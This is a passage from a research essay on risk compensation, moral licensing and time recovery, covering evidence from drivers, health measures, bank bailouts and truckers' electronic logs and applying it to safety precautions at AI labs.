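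The Munich and NHTSA results may both be right. The Munich drivers appear to have become less cautious on snow and ice, where the brakes make the most difference and a taxi driver loses money by slowing down. The American field study mostly captured normal driving, in which a motorist may go months without triggering the system. If so, average speed on ordinary roads would be a poor measure of compensation. Similarly, a study that checked only whether engineers at an AI lab became less careful in their routine work after a precaution could miss the one release they approved because of it.

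### Wilde's fixed target

Aschenbrenner and Biehl took their hypothesis from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, in which drivers regulate risk as a thermostat regulates room temperature. Each driver has a target level of risk per hour on the road. If a new device lowers the risk, the driver speeds up or pays less attention until the risk returns to the target. On this theory, engineering cannot reduce accidents in the long run. Only measures that lower the target, such as rewards for accident-free driving, can. Wilde therefore predicted an offset fraction of 1 for every safety device.

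Most researchers reject the idea that drivers hold their risk constant, because road risk varies far too much. Evans reported that deaths per mile were more than 800 percent higher on some rural American roads than on urban motorways, and more than 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988. Even within one trip, a driver faces much more danger at an intersection than between intersections, and can do little to even it out. Evans also collected 24 comparisons of actual and expected safety changes. Some safety measures had worked as expected, some had achieved less, and a few had made matters worse. If drivers held risk constant, it would have returned to its earlier level in every case.

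A defender of the theory could reply that deaths per mile are the wrong measure. Between 1983 and 1997, total road deaths in the United States stayed roughly constant while deaths per mile fell, so Americans may have responded to safer roads by driving more. Evans answered that measuring risk per hour instead of per mile cannot remove differences as large as those he reported. He also complained that supporters kept revising the theory until no observation could contradict it.

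People might still have a target for how much risk they feel. A driver on a modern motorway may feel about as safe as a driver on a country road did in 1920, though the motorway is far less dangerous. This weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply anything about how many people die. For AI developers, rejecting Wilde's theory removes the most pessimistic prediction, that a lab will run the same total risk whatever precautions it takes. Precautions could still be partly offset, or backfire as they do in Trammell's model.

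### Racing drivers

The clearest signs of offsetting among drivers come from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. Its records are unusually complete because officials log every accident, and the cars run under identical rules. Using these records, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found strong support for the idea that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010), whose study Econlib quotes, examined a rule that required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries almost disappeared, while accidents per race increased.

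Accidents rose after the restraint became compulsory, but serious injuries to drivers fell sharply. Energy-absorbing walls could also explain the fall in injuries, because race tracks began installing them in 2002, shortly after the restraint became compulsory. Anyone calculating an offset fraction has to choose which harm to count. An AI lab faces the same choice if a precaution makes catastrophic failures rarer but leads to more minor ones.

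Racing probably produces larger effects than ordinary driving because a driver who holds back loses places and prize money to one who does not. A restraint that makes a crash survivable therefore makes some overtaking moves worthwhile that were too dangerous before. This fits Trammell's explanation of the NASCAR results. Most motorists, by contrast, gain only a minute or two from driving faster and may not care about it.

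Racing drivers also differ from ordinary drivers. Historical fatality rates in the Indianapolis 500, a different American race, were 1,400 times those of ordinary drivers over the same distance, and Evans thought it implausible that one process governed both groups. This is a reason not to apply the racing results to commuters, but a weaker reason not to apply them to AI companies, which also compete for position and attract people who want to be first. Unlike a driver's decision, however, an AI release passes through several teams, any of which might object.

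### Helmets, masks and HIV prevention

Researchers have mostly failed to find that health measures make people less careful, with HIV prevention a partial exception. People often make the same argument about these measures, usually as a reason not to introduce them. For example, they say that cyclists in helmets will ride faster and that people in masks will stop washing their hands.

In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky cycling. Two supported risk compensation, three gave mixed results and 18 gave no support. In several, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. But most of the studies only observed cyclists who had chosen for themselves whether to wear a helmet, so this pattern may have arisen because cautious people tend both to wear helmets and to ride safely. The reviewers could conclude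 that reckless helmet wearers were uncommon, but they could not rule out that some wearers would have ridden even more carefully without a helmet.

A laboratory experiment avoided this problem. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) gave 80 adults either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them that it was there to hold an eye-tracking device. The participants then played a computer game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon and lost the money if the balloon burst. Those in helmets took more risks. Since a helmet offers no protection in such a game, they could not have been making a calculated response to lower danger. If the result is sound, a general feeling of safety can affect decisions that the protection does not cover. However, this was one small experiment using a game, and it did not test whether cyclists in traffic do the same.

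A similar dispute arose over masks in 2020, when some health authorities warned that they might give people a false sense of security about COVID-19. Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau examined the warning in an analysis for the *BMJ*. They found six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, in which researchers assigned some people to wear masks and also measured hand hygiene. Mask wearers did not wash their hands less in any of them, and in two they reported washing more. None of the experiments was designed to test risk compensation, and none measured whether people kept their distance. Mantzari and colleagues concluded that belief in risk compensation could do more harm than risk compensation itself, by delaying measures that work.

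Behaviour did change in HIV prevention. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid infection. Early trials compared it with a placebo and were a poor test of risk compensation, because participants did not know whether they had any protection. Studies in which people knew they were taking the drug provide better evidence. Traeger and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 such studies among men who have sex with men. Most showed an increase in sex without condoms, and the odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were about 1.6 times as high during PrEP use. Some of the increase in diagnoses may reflect more frequent testing, since clinics screen PrEP users regularly.

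The drug's protection against HIV still far outweighed the change in behavior. In the English PROUD trial, McCormack and colleagues (2016) gave 544 participants the drug either immediately or after a year's wait. Three people in the immediate group acquired HIV, compared with 20 in the delayed group, a reduction of 86 percent. Participants knew which group they were in, so this figure already includes the effect of any extra risk they took. More men in the immediate group reported sex without condoms with ten or more partners, though the two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

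PrEP prevents HIV but not chlamydia, and condoms protect against both. If people stop using condoms because they take PrEP, this can offset little of PrEP's benefit against HIV while other infections increase. A researcher who counted only HIV would miss that increase.

### What makes offsetting larger

People respond to a safety gain only if they notice it. Few car buyers know that there are steel beams inside the doors, and Evans found no case in which an invisible change like this had produced a measurable response. A visible measure can make people overconfident. Over five years in one American study, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using the painted crossings, each pedestrian was about twice as likely to be hit there. It seems that the paint made pedestrians feel safer but did not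 make drivers more careful.

An AI developer's managers will know about a precaution they approved and paid for, but they cannot feel it working the way a driver feels tyres grip the road. They depend on test results and on what colleagues tell them, so a flattering report could have the same effect as the paint.

Offsetting also grows with the reward for taking more risk. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction and decided when to cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave their car stronger acceleration, the drivers gained half a second of safety margin but gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset fraction of 0.74. The extra risk benefited them immediately because they got across sooner. A seat belt gives drivers much less safety margin to trade away, because it reduces the harm from a crash that most of them never expect to have. Evans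 argued that people respond more to how likely something unpleasant is than to how bad it would be. He thought a $20 fine did more to control speed than the risk of death.

By this reasoning, a lab would be more tempted to move faster after adopting a precaution that makes embarrassing everyday failures rarer than after one that makes a remote catastrophe less severe.

The last condition is freedom to change behaviour. Drivers can offset better brakes because they choose their own speed and following distance. Hedlund, in the lecture that described people using up added safety, also asked whether they had enough control over their actions to do so. Police can reduce that control by enforcing a speed limit, even if better brakes have made drivers want to go faster. A lab that can set its own RL budget, monitoring rate and release date has much the same freedom as a driver, but loses some of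 it if a regulator or its own board fixes any of these before training starts.

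## Experiments on moral licensing and on a simulated AI race

Moral licensing occurs when people feel that a good act has earned them credit, which makes them more willing to behave worse afterward. It can happen even if the danger has not changed, unlike when a driver brakes later because better brakes have made it safer to do so. Psychologists have studied moral licensing for 25 years, and the evidence for it has weakened as their methods have improved. They have also found evidence of the opposite pattern, in which one good act leads to another.

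### The hiring experiments

Research on moral licensing grew quickly after *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, some of the 200 students judged blatantly sexist statements, such as "Most women are not really smart". Others judged milder versions about "some women", and a third group judged none. All of them then imagined running a cement company and said whether a sales job there would suit a man or a woman better. Men who had judged the blatant statements, and mostly rejected them, leaned further towards choosing a man, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 for men in the other groups. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

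In the second experiment, which was closer to a workplace setting, 132 students each chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white man, a white woman or a black man, depending on the student's group. Students in the groups where the strongest applicant was the woman or the black man were later more inclined to say that a different job suited a man or a white person. Most students in every group chose the strongest applicant, so choosing a woman or a black man showed little about their attitudes, yet they seemed to treat the choice as a credential. A lab could likewise take credit for a filter that cost almost nothing and that it would have installed anyway.

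In the third experiment, a new experimenter who did not know about the first choice asked the second question. The effect was almost unchanged, so Monin and Miller concluded that people were reassuring themselves as well as their audience. But only 30 students took part, split across three groups.

### Corrections and replications

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and estimated the licensing effect at 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch estimated almost the same effect size in 2017.

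These estimates were probably too high, because journals prefer positive results. A small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if studies that fall short go unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, looked for this pattern in the 2017 data. They also corrected coding errors, one of which had turned an effect of about 0.5 into two effects above 3. One method of adjusting for the missing studies reduced the average to −0.05, and another to 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

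Large replications also found little evidence of moral licensing. One project repeated Monin and Miller's work with more than 3,000 people and found an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second hiring experiment online with 932 Americans and found almost no effect for ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

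Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature to avoid singling out weak ones. Doctoral students then repeated the studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Of the 25 findings tested, 73 percent had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8 percent showed licensing, 20 percent showed people acting consistently, and the rest showed neither.

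Two recent meta-analyses examined when licensing occurs. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier reviews had included only studies in which researchers predicted licensing. They added studies that had tested the same sequence of acts under other names, and the average effect across 217 effects was 0.04. Licensing appeared only when the second act was clearly bad, such as cheating. This effect disappeared after adjusting for missing studies.

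The newest meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to licensing. Across 115 experiments, it found a substantial effect when other people were observing the participants and none otherwise.

| Analysis | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott, all studies | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, second act clearly bad | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
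| Rotella and colleagues, participants observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |

This result could explain why so many online replications failed, since people filling in a survey at home have no audience. It also suggests that licensing depends more on reputation than on private conscience, contrary to Monin and Miller's small third experiment. If so, the risk would be greatest at a lab that announces its filter and then decides on monitoring in front of people who admire it for filtering. A filter known only to the training team should cause little licensing.

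### Acting consistently

The clearest evidence for consistency comes from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues found an average of 0.44 towards consistency across 37 effects from experiments with charitable or helpful requests, and adjusting for missing studies did not reduce it. One explanation is that people infer their attitudes from their actions, so someone who has helped once starts to think of themselves as helpful.

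A safety team that persuades managers to filter the training data, and later asks them for a longer testing period, is in much the same position as the blood-drive researchers. By that comparison, having agreed to the filter should make the managers more likely to agree to the longer testing. The comparison is weaker when managers set an RL budget that nobody has asked them to limit.

The effect may also depend on how much people sacrificed for the first act. Some researchers have proposed that a good deed leads to licensing when it requires no sacrifice and to consistency when it does, because only a sacrifice convinces people that they are serious. A data filter that takes little effort would then be more likely to lead to carelessness than a long pause in RL. Time recovery predicts the reverse, since a pause leaves more lost time to make up. A lab that cut its tests after a long pause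 but not after an easy filter would therefore look more like a case of time recovery than of licensing.

However, Donnelly and colleagues describe the conditions for each pattern as poorly understood, and a replication has cast doubt on at least one proposed condition. An earlier experiment had suggested that remembering a recent good deed makes people less generous, but when Rotella and Barclay repeated it in 2020, people who remembered a good deed gave more to charity.

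### Licensing inside firms

Most of these experiments tested individuals who did not have to answer to colleagues or ship a product. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong applied the theory to companies in *License to Ill* (2013). They predicted that leaders would use the moral credit from socially responsible projects to treat other people worse later, and they found that earlier responsibility tended to be associated with later irresponsibility. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) reported that companies polluted about 14 percent more after their chief executive won a prestigious award. The increase was larger where the executive's pay depended more on shares, and higher pollution was associated with better financial results.

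These correlations are a good reason not to treat a company's record of good works as evidence that it will behave well next year. They are much weaker evidence that the good works caused the harm. A company's rapid growth might win its chief executive an award and increase pollution because the company makes more goods. A company might start charitable projects because it already plans misconduct and expects criticism. The link with pay also suggests that money was part of the motive, and an executive can want money without feeling morally entitled to it.

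List and Momeni avoided some of these problems by acting as the employer. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, they hired more than 1,500 workers and varied whether the firm had a social responsibility programme. When it did, 24 percent more workers shirked their main duties. In a further experiment, described by Chicago Booth, they moved part of the workers' wages into social projects. Cheating rose by 25 percent when they moved 5 percent of the wage, and by 53 percent when they moved 29 percent. Those workers were also paid less, so some may have cheated because they felt unfairly treated.

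This is stronger evidence of causation than the company records, but it concerns temporary workers who took credit for their employer's good deed. The equivalent at an AI lab would be engineers who checked their work less carefully because the company had advertised its filter. The evidence does not show that the executives who approved the filter would later approve a careless release.

### A race between two players

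AI executives also watch their rivals when they make decisions, but the licensing experiments did not include rivals. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied decisions made against a rival in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose.

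A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

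Unsafe choices also raised the risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the race. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent for each group of players and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. For example, a winner who chose it in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The risk also applied to players who tied, but not to losers.

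The maximum risk made a large difference to what a player could expect to earn, as these averages in units show.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The table shows results for players who each stick to one choice in every round. Against a rival who always played safe, constant unsafe play was very profitable at 10 percent but ruinous at 90 percent. Against a rival who always played unsafe, it was more profitable than playing safe at every level, though only slightly at 90 percent.

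### The level of danger

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

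The offset fraction was about zero, meaning that players barely compensated for the lower maximum risk. They chose unsafe 56 percent of the time under both the 90 percent and the 60 percent maximum. Under the 90 percent maximum, this meant a risk of about 51 percent for a player who won. To run the same risk under the 60 percent maximum, players would have had to choose unsafe about 85 percent of the time.

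After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, which gives an offset fraction of about 0.03 compared with the 60 percent group. The offset fraction could not have exceeded about 0.16, because even a player who always chose unsafe faced at most a 10 percent risk. The difference in unsafe play was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which adjusted for players' characteristics. The groups differed in nationality, with South Africans making up about 69 percent of the players analysed in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

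This is evidence against strong risk compensation in the game, but the test was limited. Each player faced only one level of risk, so nobody experienced a drop in risk. The stakes were also small. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. Someone who accepts a 90 percent chance of losing a few pounds might respond differently to a risk of destroying a company.

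### The rival's last move

Since the level of danger explained so little, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. In their main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the strongest result was that players copied their rivals' unsafe choices. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Likewise, a lab that shortens its tests after filtering its data may be copying a competitor that has just shortened its own.

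Position in the race had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant in a version that left out the player's first move. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen unsafe.

### Whether early choices persisted

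Players who chose the unsafe option in the first round were more likely to choose it later. In the simplest regression, their odds of doing so were about a third higher. After controlling for the previous round and the state of the race, the difference fell to about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. This looks more like consistency than licensing, because under licensing, players who began safely would become more reckless.

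The round-by-round results are harder to interpret. In the main regressions, a player's previous choice did not reliably predict the next one. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe after a safe choice than after an unsafe one, particularly if their rival had played safe. Moral licensing would produce this pattern, but players might also have alternated to limit their accumulated risk while keeping up in the race.

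The game is a poor test of moral licensing. A risky choice could hurt only the player who made it, so playing safe was a matter of self-interest and earned little moral credit. The players also decided alone and within two minutes, whereas decisions at an AI lab pass through teams and boards and put outsiders at risk.

Players also chose their own first move. Those who opened with an unsafe move may simply have been bolder people who would have played the same way later without the first round. Because the experiment did not assign precautions at random, it could not show how a precaution affects later decisions. Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) report in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort* that studies differ in whether people choose the first act or are assigned it. Both situations can arise in an AI lab. The managers who approve a filter have chosen it, but the release team that takes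 over the model months later has inherited it and may feel neither proud of it nor committed to it.

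## Banks with new capital and truckers with electronic logs

Banks and trucking companies resemble an AI lab more closely than the players of an online game do. Regulators also measure part of what these firms do, so researchers can compare that part with the rest. American banks improved on the official measure after a rescue in 2008 and 2009, and trucking companies did so after a 2017 rule on recording drivers' hours, but both took more risk in ways the measures did not cover.

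### Government capital for banks

A bank's capital is the owners' money in the business, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The capital ratio is that money divided by the bank's assets, with safer assets usually counted at less than their full value.

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks to strengthen them. By the end of 2009, its Capital Purchase Program had put $205 billion into 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, found that the banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within categories that the capital ratios treat alike. A longer version, Duchin and Sosyura (2012), details the comparison behind this finding.

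Duchin and Sosyura read the public filings of 521 listed banks to find out which had applied for government capital. Of the 416 that applied, the government approved 329 and turned down 87. They then compared how the two groups changed from 2006–2008 to 2009–2010. The recession affected both groups, so it could not by itself explain a gap that opened between them.

Regulators tended to turn down weaker banks, which might have behaved differently anyway, so Duchin and Sosyura adjusted for each bank's finances and exposure to the crisis. In a stricter comparison, they also paired each rejected bank with an approved bank that had looked about as likely to win approval.

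The clearest evidence came from mortgages, because American lenders must report the applications they refuse as well as those they accept. The researchers could compare decisions on similar borrowers within the same census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, so they could tell whether a bank had become more willing to lend to stretched borrowers or had just received more applications from them.

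| Measure | Change at approved banks relative to rejected banks |
|---|---|
| Total mortgage lending | No significant change |
| Approval rate for riskier mortgages | +4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest earned on loans | +1.2 percentage points |
| Holdings of riskier securities | +6.8% |
| Holdings of lower-risk securities | −11.2% |
| Main capital ratio | +13.6% |
| Volatility of earnings | +33.4% |
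| Estimated risk of default | +21.4% |

A "riskier" mortgage here is one for more than about 1.8 times the borrower's annual income. Before the rescue, the two groups of banks treated applications for these mortgages alike. Afterwards, approved banks accepted more of them, though the applications they received showed no sign of having changed. Approved banks also shifted their large corporate lending towards companies with less stable cash flow.

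### How the ratios hid the risk

The rules gave every mortgage a weight of 0.5, whether the borrower was reliable or likely to default. Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital and $200 million of mortgages, which count as $100 million, so its capital ratio is 10 percent. The government adds $3 million, the most a bank of this size could receive, and the bank keeps it as cash, which counts as riskless. The ratio rises to 13 percent.

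Now the bank replaces half its mortgages with loans to riskier borrowers. If it expects to lose 1 percent of the value of a safe loan and 5 percent of a risky one, its expected losses rise by $4 million, which is more than the new capital. The ratio is still 13 percent, so an examiner who looked only at that would conclude that the bank had become safer.

The real banks did something similar on average. More capital should have made default less likely, but the estimated risk of default rose, which puts the offset fraction above 1. The estimate compares a bank's earnings and capital with the volatility of its earnings and does not count actual failures. The rise is also relative to the rejected banks, whose share of risky mortgages fell. Some of the gap therefore came from rejected banks becoming more careful, and the offset fraction could be lower if an approved bank were compared with its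 own past.

### Why the banks took more risk

The government approved 51 banks for new capital that they then declined, for example because they had enough already or disliked the conditions. Their capital ratios did not rise, yet they moved towards riskier mortgages about as much as the banks that took the money. This counts against the simplest explanation for the shift, which is that extra capital made the banks feel safe.

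Duchin and Sosyura think the banks were probably responding in part to the prospect of another rescue. A government that had judged a bank worth saving once would be more likely to save it again, and shareholders would keep the profits if its gambles succeeded. Economists call this moral hazard. The shift was larger at big banks, which had the most reason to expect a second rescue, and at banks with little capital, which were closest to needing one. Approved banks also favoured assets that would do badly in a general slump, when the government has more reason to step in.

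The 51 banks also help to rule out political pressure as an explanation. If officials had pushed banks to lend to poorer borrowers, the pressure should have fallen mainly on those that took public money and accepted its conditions. Banks that repaid the money in 2009, and so escaped those conditions, still shifted almost as much, though the result was less certain because there were so few of them.

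Loan losses at approved banks rose by 6.2 percent more than at rejected banks, and the approved banks' share prices became more volatile. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that banks with spare capital bought risky assets that were cheap in the crisis, without running much real danger. The data did not track individual loans, so the losses include some on loans made before the rescue.

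The evidence for moral hazard is good but not conclusive. Fifty-one banks are a small group, and those that declined because they were already strong may have had other reasons to take on risk. The government also didn't approve banks at random. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using only the variation in approval predicted by whether a bank's head office was in the district of a member of Congress who had helped shape the programme. This works only if that connection affects a bank's lending solely through approval. A connected bank might lend more freely because it expects help in any future crisis, whether or not it was approved. That would make the estimate of approval's effect less reliable, though it would be consistent with banks responding to the prospect of rescue.

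Other research supports the main finding. Black and Hazelwood, whose survey Duchin and Sosyura cite, found that new loans at all but the smallest rescued banks were riskier by the banks' own ratings, so staff knew about risk that the capital ratios missed. Esade's *Risky business* describes a study by Del Viva and colleagues, which used data from 1980 to 2014 and also found that rescues encouraged banks to take risks.

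The weakest 7 percent of German banks, by contrast, generally took less risk after regulators forced capital on them. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that the American banks saw the money as a sign of official backing, while the German banks saw it as a warning that regulators were watching them. The German support had little effect during crises, so timing may explain part of the difference.

### Moving risk to what nobody measures

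An AI lab could do what the American banks did without breaking its own rules. Suppose it limits RL to 100 million practice attempts as a precaution. An attempt at a maths problem in a sealed sandbox counts the same toward the limit as an attempt to manage a computer network with open internet access. A team that wanted a more capable agent could stay within the limit by replacing maths problems with network tasks. The lab would report a smaller RL run, but the model might learn more dangerous skills from it than from the run originally planned.

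A data filter could have a similar effect. Managers may watch the model's score on a test of biological knowledge, because the filter was meant to lower it. If the score stays low, they may feel free to give the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a search tool. A test of what the model has memorised would not detect this.

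In both examples the team kept its promise, so someone checking only that would find nothing wrong. A better check would look at records that staff keep for their own use, as Black and Hazelwood did with the banks' loan ratings. For the RL limit, this might be a list of the practice tasks and the level of access each gave the model.

The comparison is weakest on motive. The banks appear to have taken more risk because approval made a future rescue more likely, but a lab that pays for its own filter gets no similar protection. A law that protected labs from lawsuits once they had filtered their data would be a closer parallel. Without something like that, the bank study shows where a firm that wants more risk is likely to take it, but gives little reason to think that a filter would make a lab want more risk.

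Hidden risk would also be harder to find at a lab than at a bank. Regulators apply the same ratio to every bank, while labs largely choose their own measures and can change them. A bank's problems can also show up quickly, because many bad mortgages default within two years and investors reprice listed banks every day. A lab with hidden risk may see no sign of it until something goes wrong.

### Electronic logs for truckers

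American truck drivers may work for up to 14 hours a day and drive for 11 of them. The limits are meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigue plays a part in up to 20 percent of bus and large truck crashes. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, and many wrote down fewer than they had worked.

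The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most truckers to switch to electronic logs, which record driving time from the truck's engine and are much harder to falsify. Inspectors began enforcing the rule on 18 December 2017 and increased the penalties on 1 April 2018. The government expected the logs to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

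*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined whether truck drivers who could no longer exceed their hours had started to break other rules. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logs years before the rule required them in December 2017, so it changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as the comparison group. If the logs affected behaviour, it should have changed after December 2017 at small companies but not at these eight. The data covered four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and September 2018.

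The electronic logs reduced hours violations, as intended. Before the rule, inspectors found deliberate violations in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks), according to the researchers' own account in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* The figure fell to 8 percent in the first months of the rule and to 6 percent once the penalties increased.

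Citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose over the same period. Owner-operators received an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, an increase of about 43 percent. The increase was 19 percent for companies with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent for large companies. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers estimated that the rule had raised unsafe driving violations by 26 percent among single-truck companies, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

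The weekly number of crashes rose by 11.6 percent among owner-operators and by a similar amount among companies with two to six trucks. Large companies had a slight drop that could have been due to chance. Scott and colleagues concluded only that crashes at small firms had not fallen relative to those at large ones and might have risen.

Measured against the government's forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes, the offset fraction was 1 if crashes stayed level and above 1 if the rule made them rise. This result depends on the forecast, as Peltzman's depended on his projection. Walton College notes that research has found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link between unsafe driving and such crashes. If better rest prevents fewer crashes than the government assumed, drivers offset less than the formula implies, although roads would still be no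 safer.

### Disputes over the trucking study

The most serious criticism concerns miles driven. Overdrive, a magazine for owner-operators, reported that the study had not controlled for these or for who caused each crash. If small companies won more business in 2018, their trucks would have had more crashes and citations even if drivers behaved as before. Scott and colleagues tried to account for this with a national index of freight shipments and the numbers of registered companies and inspections. These are reasonable substitutes for mileage, but a national index would miss freight that moved from large companies to small ones.

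Extra mileage is less of a concern for the fall in hours violations, which is measured as a share of inspections and does not grow just because trucks drive further. The figures for unsafe driving and crashes are counts, so extra miles could raise them. But the 26 percent rise in unsafe driving violations that remained after the researchers' adjustments seems too large for mileage alone to explain.

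An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* had seen speeding violations fall. He thought this was because companies often buy the logs as part of a system that also reports each truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when a manager can see their speed. Both findings could be true, because a fleet has a manager who can read the speed reports, while an owner-operator answers only to customers. The analyst did not dispute the findings on crashes.

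Later evidence has not supported the government's forecast. Research on road deaths before and after the rule found no reduction and a possible increase. Five years after strict enforcement began, the government could not confirm that the logs had made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Before the rule, companies that used electronic logs had fewer crashes, but careful companies may have been more likely to buy the logs.

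Some drivers have also learned to falsify the new logs. CarrierAtlas describes government-registered devices that let users edit their records without authorisation. A driver with one of these can exceed the hours limit and still appear to comply, so he doesn't need to speed to make up time.

### Why this is time recovery

Electronic logs reduced truckers' working time. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile or the load, so fewer hours meant less income unless they covered more ground in each one. A log does not help a speeding truck stop sooner or protect anyone in a crash, so it gave truckers no new margin of safety to use up, unlike the better brakes given to the taxi drivers in Munich.

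Before the rule, Overdrive quoted the head of a financial services firm for owner-operators, who expected the industry to lose 8 to 12 percent of its miles. A driver who loses 10 percent of his driving time must average about 67 miles an hour instead of 60 to cover the same distance. Scott, Balthrop and Miller attributed the unsafe driving to this loss of output in the 2019 version of *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* Balthrop told Bus and Motorcoach News that drivers seemed to be compressing their routes into the time they had left.

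The pattern across companies fits this explanation. Owner-operators had broken the hours rules most often, so they lost the most driving time, and their unsafe driving increased the most. Large companies had little lost time to make up, and their driving barely changed.

Risk compensation could produce some of the same pattern. A driver who has slept properly may feel alert enough to go faster, and the drivers who lost the most hours presumably gained the most rest. Comparing small companies with large ones cannot separate risk compensation from time recovery. It would be more useful to compare drivers paid by the hour with drivers paid by the mile, because hourly drivers gain nothing by making up lost miles. Until someone does that, time recovery is the more likely explanation, because drivers trying to recover lost miles have a direct financial reason to speed even if they do not think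 the road has become safer.

Because the logs let inspectors check hours easily, drivers made up the time by speeding and in other ways that inspectors could not check with the logs. Criminologists call this offence displacement. As with the banks' move into riskier mortgages, the official measure influenced where the extra risk went. But the truckers were trying to recover lost income, while the banks were probably counting on a rescue.

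### Lost time at an AI lab

A lab with a fixed release date is in a similar position when a precaution takes longer than planned. Suppose it planned six weeks of testing but pauses RL for two weeks to investigate a problem. Testing comes last, so it is the easiest stage to shorten, and the lab may cut it to four weeks. The lab can still truthfully report that it paused for the full two weeks, just as a speeding trucker can show an inspector a clean log.

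If labs cut testing to make up time lost to a precaution, a lab that postpones its release by the same amount should cut little or no testing. If the cause is risk compensation, managers who trusted a filter might shorten testing even if the filter had caused no delay. Comparing internal schedules from before and after a precaution could therefore help separate the two causes, provided that nothing else delayed the release.

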